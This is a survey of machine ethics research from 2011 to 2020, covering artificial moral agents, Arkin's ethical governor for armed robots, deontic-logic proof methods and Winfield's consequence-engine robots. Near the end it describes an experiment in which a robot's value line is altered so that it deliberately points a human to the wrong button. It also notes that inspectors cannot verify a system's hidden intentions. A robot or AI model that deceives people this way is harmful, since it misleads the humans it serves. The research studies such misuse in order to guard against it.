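# Machine ethics from 2011 to 2020

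## Machine ethics in 2011 and Wallach and Allen's framework

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines choose their actions by moral considerations. Philosophers and computer scientists built the field together, and in 2011 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson collected its early work in the anthology *Machine Ethics*. They begin by distinguishing ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. Ethics for users treats the machine as a tool that a person has a duty to use properly. Robot ethics, the study of what the people who design, sell and use robots ought to do, starts from this view. Ethics for machines puts moral principles, or a procedure for finding them, into the machine. The practical reason for doing so is that some machines act autonomously. A Roomba, unlike an ordinary vacuum cleaner, moves around the room without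 anyone steering it, and supervising its every move would defeat the purpose of having it.

Isaac Asimov explored the idea before the field existed, in robot stories he collected in 1950 as *I, Robot*. The stories centre on three laws that govern every robot and the ways those laws conflict. Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, the earliest use recorded in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018). In 2005 the AAAI, an American society for AI research, held a symposium on the subject, which led to the anthology. In 2009, between the symposium and the anthology, Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary.

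Two kinds of moral theory recur throughout this work. A consequentialist theory, such as utilitarianism, judges an action entirely by its consequences. A deontological theory, such as Immanuel Kant's, makes an action's rightness depend on something other than consequences, such as whether it keeps to a duty.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

In a chapter of the anthology, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how far ethics enters into their workings. An ethical-impact agent has moral effects whether or not anyone designed it with ethics in mind. In Qatar, for example, robot jockeys replaced young boys in camel races, which freed the boys from slavery. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built in constraints, such as those that keep a cash machine from cheating the bank or the customer. An explicit ethical agent reasons with moral information represented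 inside it. Moor compared it to a chess program, which represents the board, lists the legal moves and rates them. An explicit ethical agent would represent a situation, list the possible actions and rate them by an ethical theory. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), and humans are the only example so far.

Moor thought the explicit agent was the right target. Susan Leigh Anderson called it the ultimate goal of the field, because she thought people would accept a machine as ethical only if it could state the principle behind its actions. But several contributors to the anthology who were building ethical software did not want machines to make moral decisions on their own, and Moor doubted that anyone yet understood ethics or learning well enough, or could give a computer the necessary common sense.

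### The framework of *Moral Machines*

Moor's framework had four steps, while Wallach and Allen's used two sliding scales, one for a system's autonomy and one for its sensitivity to moral considerations. Examples in the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* (2022) show why one scale would not be enough. A hammer ranks lowest on both scales. A child safety lock has a little sensitivity but no autonomy. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and hardly any sensitivity, while a program that advises on medical ethics has the reverse.

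Wallach and Allen use "operational morality" for devices whose moral quality comes entirely from their designers, as with the lock. A machine has "functional morality" once it can itself assess a moral challenge and respond to it, by adjusting its behaviour to the harm it might cause or the duty it might neglect. It does not have to be conscious to do this. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) admitted that they disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind, but thought the engineering could go ahead either way.

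*Moral Machines* then classifies the ways of building an artificial moral agent, a machine with some capacity to recognise moral considerations and act on them. Top-down design gives the machine a moral theory or a set of rules to apply. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots and Selmer Bringsjord's work in deontic logic are examples. Wallach and Allen concluded that no machine could apply utilitarianism or Kant's ethics fast enough for real-time decisions. An action's consequences have no natural end, so a utilitarian program would never finish adding them up, and Allen and colleagues added that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none. This conclusion fits whole theories better than limited rules, since Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already programmed a single principle, the doctrine of double effect, to settle trolley cases, in which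 a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one.

In bottom-up design, a machine learns moral behaviour from cases, feedback or experience. Wallach and Allen worried that moral habits evolved in a simulated world might fail in the physical one. Childhood, the obvious model for moral learning, is also unreliable, since some children grow up to behave immorally. Misselhorn is more critical, arguing that nobody can say exactly when such a system has learned enough or reconstruct how it reached a decision, and would restrict such systems to the laboratory.

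A hybrid design starts with a preset framework of values and adapts it to the setting through learning. It is the natural compromise, but in 2022 Misselhorn still described it as being at an early stage.

After 2011 Wallach put more emphasis on human responsibility. In *Engineering for Responsibility*, a talk at a conference on governing new technologies, Wallach (2013) named two hard problems, the familiar one of implementing norms and a group of "framing problems". The framing problems were how a system can detect that a situation is ethically significant, pick out the essential information, and determine when it has considered enough. Much of the talk concerned people. Wallach wanted clear lines of responsibility before anyone deployed a new system, and a rule that machines must not make decisions that kill human beings. This shift was not a reversal, since Allen and colleagues had written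 in 2006 that if artificial moral agents proved hard to develop or manage, the answer was more human intervention. Wallach's later writing took up value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people value.

### A patient who refuses medication

Suppose a care robot brings medicine to a competent adult, who refuses it. Should the robot accept the refusal or try again? Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) studied this dilemma in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, with a human health worker instead of a robot. Their cases can be used to compare the designs.

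The Andersons and Armen had written a small top-down program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, it multiplies a pleasure score from −2 to +2 by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then adds up the products. A patient with an infection that will probably kill him might refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. If his death is entered as very unpleasant and very likely, accepting the refusal scores −1.6. If recovery after a second attempt to persuade him is entered as very pleasant and somewhat likely, trying again scores +1, so Jeremy would recommend trying again. The ethicists would accept the refusal because the decision is fully the patient's own. The deontological rule "accept every refusal by a competent adult" gives the same answer, but it fails for a patient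 who refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer, a case in which the ethicists would try again.

A bottom-up robot would start with no duties and train on records of past refusals and what good nurses did next. Marcello Guarini built a similar system for a different problem, a neural network that classifies cases of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable. On the ward, such a network might classify ordinary refusals well. But a nurse would get no usable explanation of why it had left a particular patient alone, and its mistakes on unfamiliar cases would affect patients.

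The Andersons' own method combines elements from each side. Their first version, MedEthEx, scores both actions on three duties: preventing harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting autonomy. The scale runs from −2, a serious violation, to +2, full satisfaction. For the religious patient, accepting scores −2, −2 and +2, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting is the better action, so the scores for trying again are subtracted from its scores, giving −4, −4 and +3. Four such cases made up the training set.

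| Treatment and reason for refusal | Ethicists' answer | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic; religious belief | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief of some viral symptoms; false rumour about the drug | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy; denial of the cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Removal of a facial growth; resignation and depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

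Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014) generalised the method to any dilemma with two possible actions. GenEth learns a principle made of alternative clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every duty difference. An action is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. Initially, the minimums are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. The program then raises them until no training case satisfies the principle when its two actions are swapped. If raising a minimum also excludes a correct case, the program adds another clause to cover it.

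GenEth also starts without a fixed list of duties. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a missing feature or a finer scale.

MedEthEx learned a principle from the four refusals in the table, and the principle also covered the other 14 possible cases of the dilemma. Under this principle, a health worker should try again to persuade the patient if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. A nurse can read this rule, and the program can trace a recommendation back to the clause and the training case behind it.

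The Andersons evaluated GenEth with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or about 88%. This figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases from the system's training. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question, but they disagreed with it most over refused treatment, the dilemma discussed here.

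People had also already turned each situation in the test into scores, a step that a working robot must do itself. The Andersons dealt with this in a limited way in their first demonstration, described in Scientific American, in which a robot used an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient about medication. A supervisor told the robot when a dose was due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur. The duty scores then changed as time passed.

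Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine how this would work in a care home. A resident deep in conversation puts off taking a comfort medicine, and the robot lets him because little is at stake. Later, when he will soon be in pain without the medicine, he ignores a second reminder, and the robot fetches a nurse. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran the method in both a simulated and a physical robot.

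Misselhorn still counts the Andersons' care system as top-down, because the rules stay rigid once the program has learned them. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019) mainly objects to relying on the judgement of ethicists, who disagree more than experts in other fields and have a weaker claim to be consulted than the people who live with the robot. It proposes a true hybrid instead. Designers would interview older people to find the values that matter in care, such as health, privacy and autonomy. The robot would then present scenarios to its own user, build a profile of how that person ranks the values, and keep correcting the profile. If the user refused, the robot would press an anxious patient harder than a fiercely independent one.

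Misselhorn sees a danger in this because some old people have come to believe they do not deserve treatment, and a faithful profile would record that belief as a preference. Another danger is that a robot that has learned to leave an independent patient alone will also do so when his refusal rests on a false rumour. The Andersons' autonomy score was meant to distinguish that sort of refusal from an informed one.

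### Whether to build artificial moral agents

The case for building them, as Allen and colleagues and the Andersons make it, runs roughly as follows.

1. People are handing more and more tasks to machines that act without an operator, and some of those tasks can hurt someone.
2. Engineers cannot foresee everything such a machine will do. Hundreds of them work on separate parts, and no one person may grasp how the whole will respond to something new.
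3. Nobody can approve each action as it happens without losing the benefit of autonomy.
4. To avoid harm in a situation that nobody foresaw, the machine must therefore detect the possible harm itself and choose accordingly.
5. So machines that do these tasks need some capacity for moral decisions.

Drew McDermott argues in the anthology that machines will almost certainly never act morally or immorally. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in the *Introduction* to the part of the book on such doubts, report that he models ethical dilemmas on temptation, where self-interest conflicts with what one knows is right. He attributes this conflict to the peculiar construction of the human brain and thinks it is virtually impossible to automate. The editors answer that few ethicists would accept this definition. A dilemma is usually a case where one does not know which action is right, and a machine can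 face that without being tempted. Their answer seems good enough for explicit ethical agents, but it does not show that a machine with nothing at stake could be a full ethical agent.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the reasons given for building moral machines. They answer the claim that such machines are inevitable by distinguishing between being in a morally charged setting and having a moral role there. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works in a life-and-death setting, but the human operator makes every decision. They answer the argument from unpredictability by saying that people can restrict where a machine operates. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, but this did not matter because it could only play Go. They also argue that preventing harm does not make a machine moral, since no one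 calls lawn mowers moral for having guards or lift doors moral for having sensors. They want designers to talk about "safe" robots, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

They also reject the other benefits that machine ethicists promise. They argue that consistent moral judgement is worth having only if we already know the right answers, and that it is odd to ask the public to trust machines promoted for being unpredictable. A machine that blocks immoral use may block the wrong thing. For example, a car that will not start for a driver who has been drinking could trap a woman fleeing a violent partner.

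Their point about restricting the setting is their strongest objection, because premises 3 and 4 matter only if people choose to put autonomous machines in open-ended places. Misselhorn similarly calls the inevitability conditional. The care robot could call a nurse at every refusal, with no ethics software. The Andersons' robot also eventually calls a nurse, but it uses its principle to judge when. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how many nurses there are and how often the principle is wrong, and neither side gives figures for either.

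In a joint reply, Poulsen, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) count implicit agents, which designers build to avoid unethical outcomes, as artificial moral agents too. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reserve the term for robots that reason morally on their own, beyond questions of safety. Some of the "safe robots" they recommend are already moral agents on the wider definition, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. Explicit agents remain in dispute. Defenders of explicit agents have since reviewed the objections individually and concluded that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly. Others argue directly against the moratorium and say the presumption should favour allowing the sale of such machines.

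## Checking actions against coded rules: Arkin's governor and Bringsjord's logic

Two of the field's best-known top-down designs check a robot's actions one at a time. People write the rules in advance, ordinary control software proposes an action, and a separate program compares it with the rules before the robot acts. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to design such a check for armed robots. Selmer Bringsjord, who led the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted a stricter check that would require a formal proof that the robot's action was permissible.

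### The ethical governor

Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and can block a proposed attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it does not look for targets. The laws of war supply prohibitions that apply on every mission. The rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force on a particular mission, add more prohibitions, as well as obligations to attack.

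The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force and a person has accepted responsibility for it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out a procedure that amounts to four checks:

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. Its perception software labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. Below the threshold the robot may try to get a better look, but it may not fire.
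2. No prohibition may apply. A prohibition is a logical formula, such as "the target is identified and is near a cultural landmark". If any of these formulas is true, the governor blocks the attack.
3. An obligation must require force. The robot does not fire at an enemy merely because no rule forbids it.
4. The expected harm to civilians and their property must be proportionate to the target's military importance. The governor searches for the way of attacking that is likely to succeed with the least harm, and discards any option that would break a prohibition. It then compares the remaining harm with a limit from a table. For the least important targets the table allows no collateral harm, and for the most important it allows even a high level.

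If a check fails, the robot holds fire, and if a prohibition caused the failure, the governor reports which one. If an enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take him prisoner.

Arkin's group tested this in a simulator, using a drone whose control software was set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack. Although the identification is secure, the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and it reports this reason to the commander.

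In another scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition protects the convoy, and an obligation requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor rejects any option that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war protect it. It also rejects any option that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so much harm. It finds an option that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The table allows limited harm for a target of this importance, so the drone may fire.

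These simulations show that the program applies its rules as written, but not that a robot would protect civilians. The researchers built the scenarios by hand, made up the damage estimates and the table of limits, and assumed that the drone had identified its targets correctly. Arkin and his co-authors wrote that such accurate identification was not yet possible in most situations, yet the later checks depend on it. If the software mistook a wedding party in an open field for enemy soldiers, no landmark would be nearby to trigger a prohibition, and the governor might treat the guests as a lawful target.

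The group planned for some mistakes by adding a companion program, the ethical adaptor. It keeps a number that stands for guilt and raises it when an attack does more damage than the governor predicted. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated attack, the governor predicted no civilian harm, but two civilians died and a building was badly damaged. The guilt value rose to 57.75. A value of 100 would have disarmed the robot for the rest of the mission. The weights used to calculate guilt were arbitrary too, and the adaptor can respond only after the harm is done.

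The idea of a governor spread beyond weapons. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin described a version for people with early Parkinson's disease. A small humanoid robot steps in when the relationship between patient and caregiver goes beyond acceptable bounds, using rules drawn from occupational therapy manuals. Other groups had built comparable checks for underwater vehicles and civilian drones. Arkin still thought battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away".

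### The dispute over armed robots

Arkin's larger claim was that future robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he assumes that wars will continue and observes that soldiers still commit atrocities after some 150 years of humanitarian law. A robot would therefore only need to be better than a human soldier, not perfect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* treats this comparison as Arkin's main point and notes that he relies mainly on a 2006 study of US troops in Iraq by the Army's Surgeon General.

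The troops in the study were fighting a counterinsurgency, but Arkin (2015), in *Counterpoint*, would keep the robots out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. He would limit them to narrow missions in wars between states, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. A fair test would compare robots with soldiers on those same missions, where soldiers may also behave better.

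Arkin next argues that robots can avoid the causes of human misconduct. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It need not have fear or anger, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. Arkin's example is the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

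The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2012) objected in *Losing Humanity* that such weapons would also lack the human qualities that hold people back from killing civilians. Earlier that year, Arkin and his co-authors had argued that the laws of war already contain much of our compassion, so a robot that strictly obeyed them would in effect show compassion to civilians and the wounded. This is a reasonable argument about unlawful killings, but it does not address the case of a soldier who could lawfully shoot an armed child and decides not to.

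The argument also assumes that software can apply the laws of war well enough, and the critics' case is strongest against this assumption. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigned against these weapons, argued that no sensor can reliably tell civilians from combatants and that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian to put into code. The laws of war define a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, so applying the definition takes common sense. Sharkey also distinguished the easy problem of proportionality, choosing the least harmful way to attack, from the hard problem of deciding whether the military gain is worth the civilian deaths. The governor's search deals with the easy problem. For the hard one, the governor looks up an answer that people put in a table before the mission, when they could not have known all the circumstances of the attack.

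*Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that telling a fighter from a frightened civilian can depend on tone of voice, facial expression or body language. It also argues that the legal test of proportionality is what a "reasonable military commander" would do, and that programmers cannot work this out for situations they have not foreseen.

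Arkin replied that saying a machine cannot be built does not make it true, and that he saw no fundamental scientific barrier. He expected progress to be slow and come first in the narrow missions. The restriction to those missions did not reassure Human Rights Watch and IHRC. Defenders of cluster munitions had also pointed to lawful uses, such as attacking a military target in an empty desert, but armies later used the weapons widely in populated areas.

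The two sides also disagreed about blame. Human Rights Watch warned that the law would be a weaker deterrent because it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable. Arkin answered that a robot is not a moral agent, so responsibility always falls on people, whether scientists, manufacturers, policymakers, commanders or soldiers. That settles who ought to answer for a robot's attack, but a court would still have to find one of these people at fault for a decision that none of them made.

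Arkin concluded from these premises that the research should continue, and that if the robots proved better, there might be a moral duty to use them. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch had itself called for precision-guided weapons in cities on humanitarian grounds. But he supported a moratorium on deploying the robots until researchers could show a benefit to civilians, and said he was not averse to a ban if that goal proved unreachable. Human Rights Watch also wanted national moratoria, but as a step towards a permanent ban on development, production and use.

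Arkin has since worked on benchmarks for the US military research agency DARPA. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose rating a weapon's legal compliance with a number and its ethical abilities beyond the law with letters. One such ability is finding an alternative to shooting a child soldier. They reuse the hospital scenario as a test case. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 states agreed at the UN in 2013 to begin talks on autonomous weapons. A later expert group had until 2026 to formulate elements of a possible agreement by consensus, which lets any one state block a ban.

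### Proof before action

The governor can use fairly simple logic because the laws of war state most of their prohibitions plainly. Arkin and his co-authors thought that health care would need deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Bringsjord had already proposed using it there. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wanted robots to perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

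People first choose an ethical code, which might be utilitarian, Kantian or a hospital's own rules. Logicians translate it into formulas and add facts about the setting, including the floor plan. Before each significant action, a theorem prover searches for a proof that the code permits it. If the prover cannot determine whether the action is permitted, the robot stops and people decide. Bringsjord and his co-authors preferred proof to testing because a program can pass every test and still fail on the next case. However, a false premise, such as a formula that describes the ward wrongly, can lead to a valid proof that a harmful action is permitted.

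Their example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and another could delay a patient's expensive pain medicine to save money. The researchers wrote four candidate codes and asked which guaranteed the best outcome. Only the code that ruled out both actions did. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the robots fulfil their obligations, but the example shows how overseers could compare codes before installing one.

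The basic operator is easy to state. In standard deontic logic, O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*". An action is forbidden if it ought not to happen, and permitted if it is not forbidden. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", two axioms matter here:

- O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If it ought to be that *p* leads to *q*, and *p* ought to be, then *q* ought to be.
- O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something ought to be, its opposite is not also something that ought to be.

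The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this logic fails in an ordinary situation. In the version by Bringsjord and his co-authors, a surgeon called Jones neglects to perform an operation. Here *s* means that Jones operates, and *t* means that he tells the patient he will operate.

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to operate | O*s* |
| It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient | O(*s* → *t*) |
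| If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will | ¬*s* → O¬*t* |
| He does not operate | ¬*s* |

All four statements can be true together. Yet the top two, with the first axiom, give O*t*, meaning Jones ought to tell the patient. The bottom two give O¬*t*, meaning he ought not to. The second axiom rules out having both, so the four statements lead to a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot using this logic could "prove" that any action was permissible. This would happen just when someone had already failed in a duty, which is when a robot on a ward might most need guidance.

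Bringsjord and his co-authors admitted that they had so far based their method on the assumption that everyone meets their obligations, and said they were working on logics that could handle cases where someone doesn't. They also expected speed to be a problem, since more expressive logics take longer to search. They advised against using robots in life-or-death situations where people cannot state the governing principles in clear English.

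A later project for the US Navy tried to speed up checking by splitting it into two stages. Simple logic would check every decision very quickly, and only the hard cases would go on to slower reasoning. Rensselaer illustrated the plan with a robot medic carrying urgent medicine that meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone. Without traction he could bleed to death, but traction will cause him extreme pain. Bringsjord argued that the robot must reason for itself in such cases because no rules written in advance can cover everything that happens in war. Human Rights Watch drew the opposite conclusion from much the same premise.

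### Automating double effect

The medic must decide whether it may cause harm for the sake of a greater good, and the doctrine of double effect addresses this kind of problem. The doctrine allows an act with a harmful side effect if the harm is neither intended nor the means to the good, and the good sufficiently outweighs it. Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier trolley program used a simpler logic. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wanted a logic that could properly represent an agent's intentions.

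They used the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines a standard method for tracking how events change the world with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. Its obligation operator ties each duty to a situation, which avoids Chisholm's contradiction. Statements about knowledge and belief can also lead a program to false conclusions. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but does not know that the killer is Moe. A naive program would swap "Moe" for "the knife's owner" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The researchers' theorem prover, ShadowProver, prevents this by temporarily replacing each statement about knowledge or belief with a plain symbol, so that an ordinary prover cannot alter the statement's contents.

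Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list these conditions for an act:

- The act is not forbidden.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not be in a situation where the act is necessary.

They tested the doctrine on two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people on the main track. In the switch case, the agent can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the push case, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it, which will kill him. Each death has a value of −1, so saving two people and killing one gives a net gain of 1 in either case, more than the set amount of 0.5. Neither act is forbidden, and in both the agent intends only to save the two.

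The switch and push cases differ only on the condition about means. To test this condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does not, the bad effect was a means. In the switch case, the trolley still turns away and the two survive when the single person is deleted, so his death is a side effect. Deleting him from the push case leaves nothing to stop the trolley, and the two die, so his death is a means. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing, as most people do.

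| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the case | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check whether the harm is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

The checks on prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. About two seconds per case is slow for a vehicle, and these cases involve only three people and a trolley. The 2006 proposal had allowed for up to four million formulas. In a logic this expressive, there is also no general guarantee that the prover will reach an answer.

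Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the test for means is rough. It deletes the person from the scenario, not just his death, even though his body stops the trolley and the rescue would work just as well if he survived.

The researchers also supplied the duty to save the two people as a premise, and the program derived the agent's intention from it. They defended this by pointing out that experimenters also tell human subjects that the goal is to save the pair. But a robot on a real track would have to work out for itself whom it ought to rescue.

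They left out the last condition in the list, about preferring a different situation, because it requires difficult reasoning about what would be true if things were different. That condition was also meant to ensure that the act is unavoidable. Without it, diverting the trolley into the single person could still pass the remaining conditions even if the agent could stop the trolley with a brake and hurt nobody. Arkin's governor, though simple, does look for the least harmful way to attack.

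The program also cannot handle uncertainty. In its scenarios the trolley is certain to kill anyone in front of it, whereas the medic knows only that the Marine might bleed to death. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe an extension that permits self-sacrifice by letting an agent use harm as a means if it knows that only it will be harmed. Their reasoning algorithm was still a sketch that met only some of their own requirements.

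Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also hoped to use the doctrine to check systems that other people had built by different methods, including neural networks. This requires knowing what a system intends. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and hit the dog intentionally, so only the other complies with the doctrine, although an observer would see no difference. An inspector who cannot examine a system's intentions directly could only ask the system and trust its answer, and so could not verify that it complies.

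## Robot ethics and guidelines for designers

Arkin's and Bringsjord's programs compare a proposed action with written rules. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, built a robot that predicts the results of each possible action and compares them. He also helped to write guidelines and standards for robot makers, and came to see that work as more pressing. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield describes machine ethics as basic research by a very small community and says that no ethical robots yet exist in the real world. Robot ethics, by contrast, has a large community that is already producing standards and policy.

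### The consequence engine

Until 2014 Winfield thought a moral machine was impossible. He changed his mind after thinking about someone who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. To step in, a bystander needs both good will and the ability to foresee the fall. Roboticists could already foresee such things with the simulators they use to test their code. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) connected a simulator, which they called a consequence engine, to a small wheeled robot.

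The engine simulates each of the robot's possible next actions and scores the outcome for the robot and for the human. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. In their illustration, the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
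| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it takes an action that is safe for itself. In this case it goes right and risks a collision, because every other action lets the human fall. The rule resembles Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to allow harm through inaction. Unlike Arkin's governor, which can only restrain a robot, this rule can make a robot start a rescue.

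For the trials, the group marked out a virtual hole 60 cm square in a small arena. A second robot stood in for the human. It could not detect the hole, but it steered away from obstacles, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing covered 300 seconds of simulated movement, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for each of 30 actions. The conditions were favourable because overhead cameras tracked both robots, the researchers had programmed the hole's position in advance, and the engine ran on a laptop.

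The robot saved the single proxy human in every run. The group then added a second proxy, also heading for the hole. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that in 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

In many of the failures, the robot clearly had time to save one proxy. But the engine ran again every half second, and nothing committed the robot to its previous choice. It would start towards one proxy, then calculate that the other needed help and turn round, until it was too late to save either. The robot did better when small differences in starting position or timing put one proxy in detectable danger first.

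The group had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two proxies, partly because Winfield thought ethicists should write it. Whom to save is a moral question, but the robot could have avoided dithering by simply picking a proxy at random and sticking with it. It would then usually have saved one. A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov's robots do this in *The Robots of Dawn*.

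In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view that the robot attends to only one kind of moral consideration, consequences, and so does much less than choose the right action all things considered. Winfield counts the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, but also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot depart from its rule or justify what it did.

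*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, criticises the consequence engine mainly for the cost of careful experiments. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) tried to prove how the engine would behave instead of relying on experiments. They rebuilt it for a simulated grid of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might move towards it, and had a program check every possible course of events. They proved, for this grid only, that a human never fell in when the robot had registered the danger and had a safe path to that person. They could not prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

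### One line of code

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later applied the idea to humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) puts the prediction and scoring in a separate "ethical layer", partly so that engineers can inspect and verify it independently of the rest of the robot, though the separation also makes the layer easy to subvert.

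Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a game. One button brings a reward and another a penalty, and only the robot has information about which is which. A second robot plays the human and heads for one of the buttons. The first robot can do nothing, go to either button, or point at either, and it assumes that the human will go wherever it points. For each option, it predicts the outcome for the human (*h*) and for itself (*r*). One line of code combines these into the value that the robot tries to maximise.

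| Value to maximise | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| *h* | Pointed out the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| *r* | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human was doing |
| −*h* | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

The published traces show only three runs of each case, which is enough to support the claim that such a change is possible in this robot. Vanderelst and Winfield go further and conclude that engineering cannot prevent the misuse of robots and that ethical robots will increase the risk unless legislation governs the people who build them.

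The robot was easy to alter partly because its values were kept in one line of code. A robot that had learned its values as thousands of numerical weights would have no such line to edit, though it would also be harder to verify. Either kind of robot must predict what would hurt people in order to protect them, and whoever controls it can use that prediction for something else. An ethical design therefore cannot guarantee ethical behaviour once someone else can alter it.

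Engineering can still help prevent misuse. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that stops working unless a secure server confirms its ethical rules, but set the idea aside because it would not deter a determined designer or hacker. A safeguard that stopped only casual tampering would be worth including, just as laws are useful even though they do not deter everyone.

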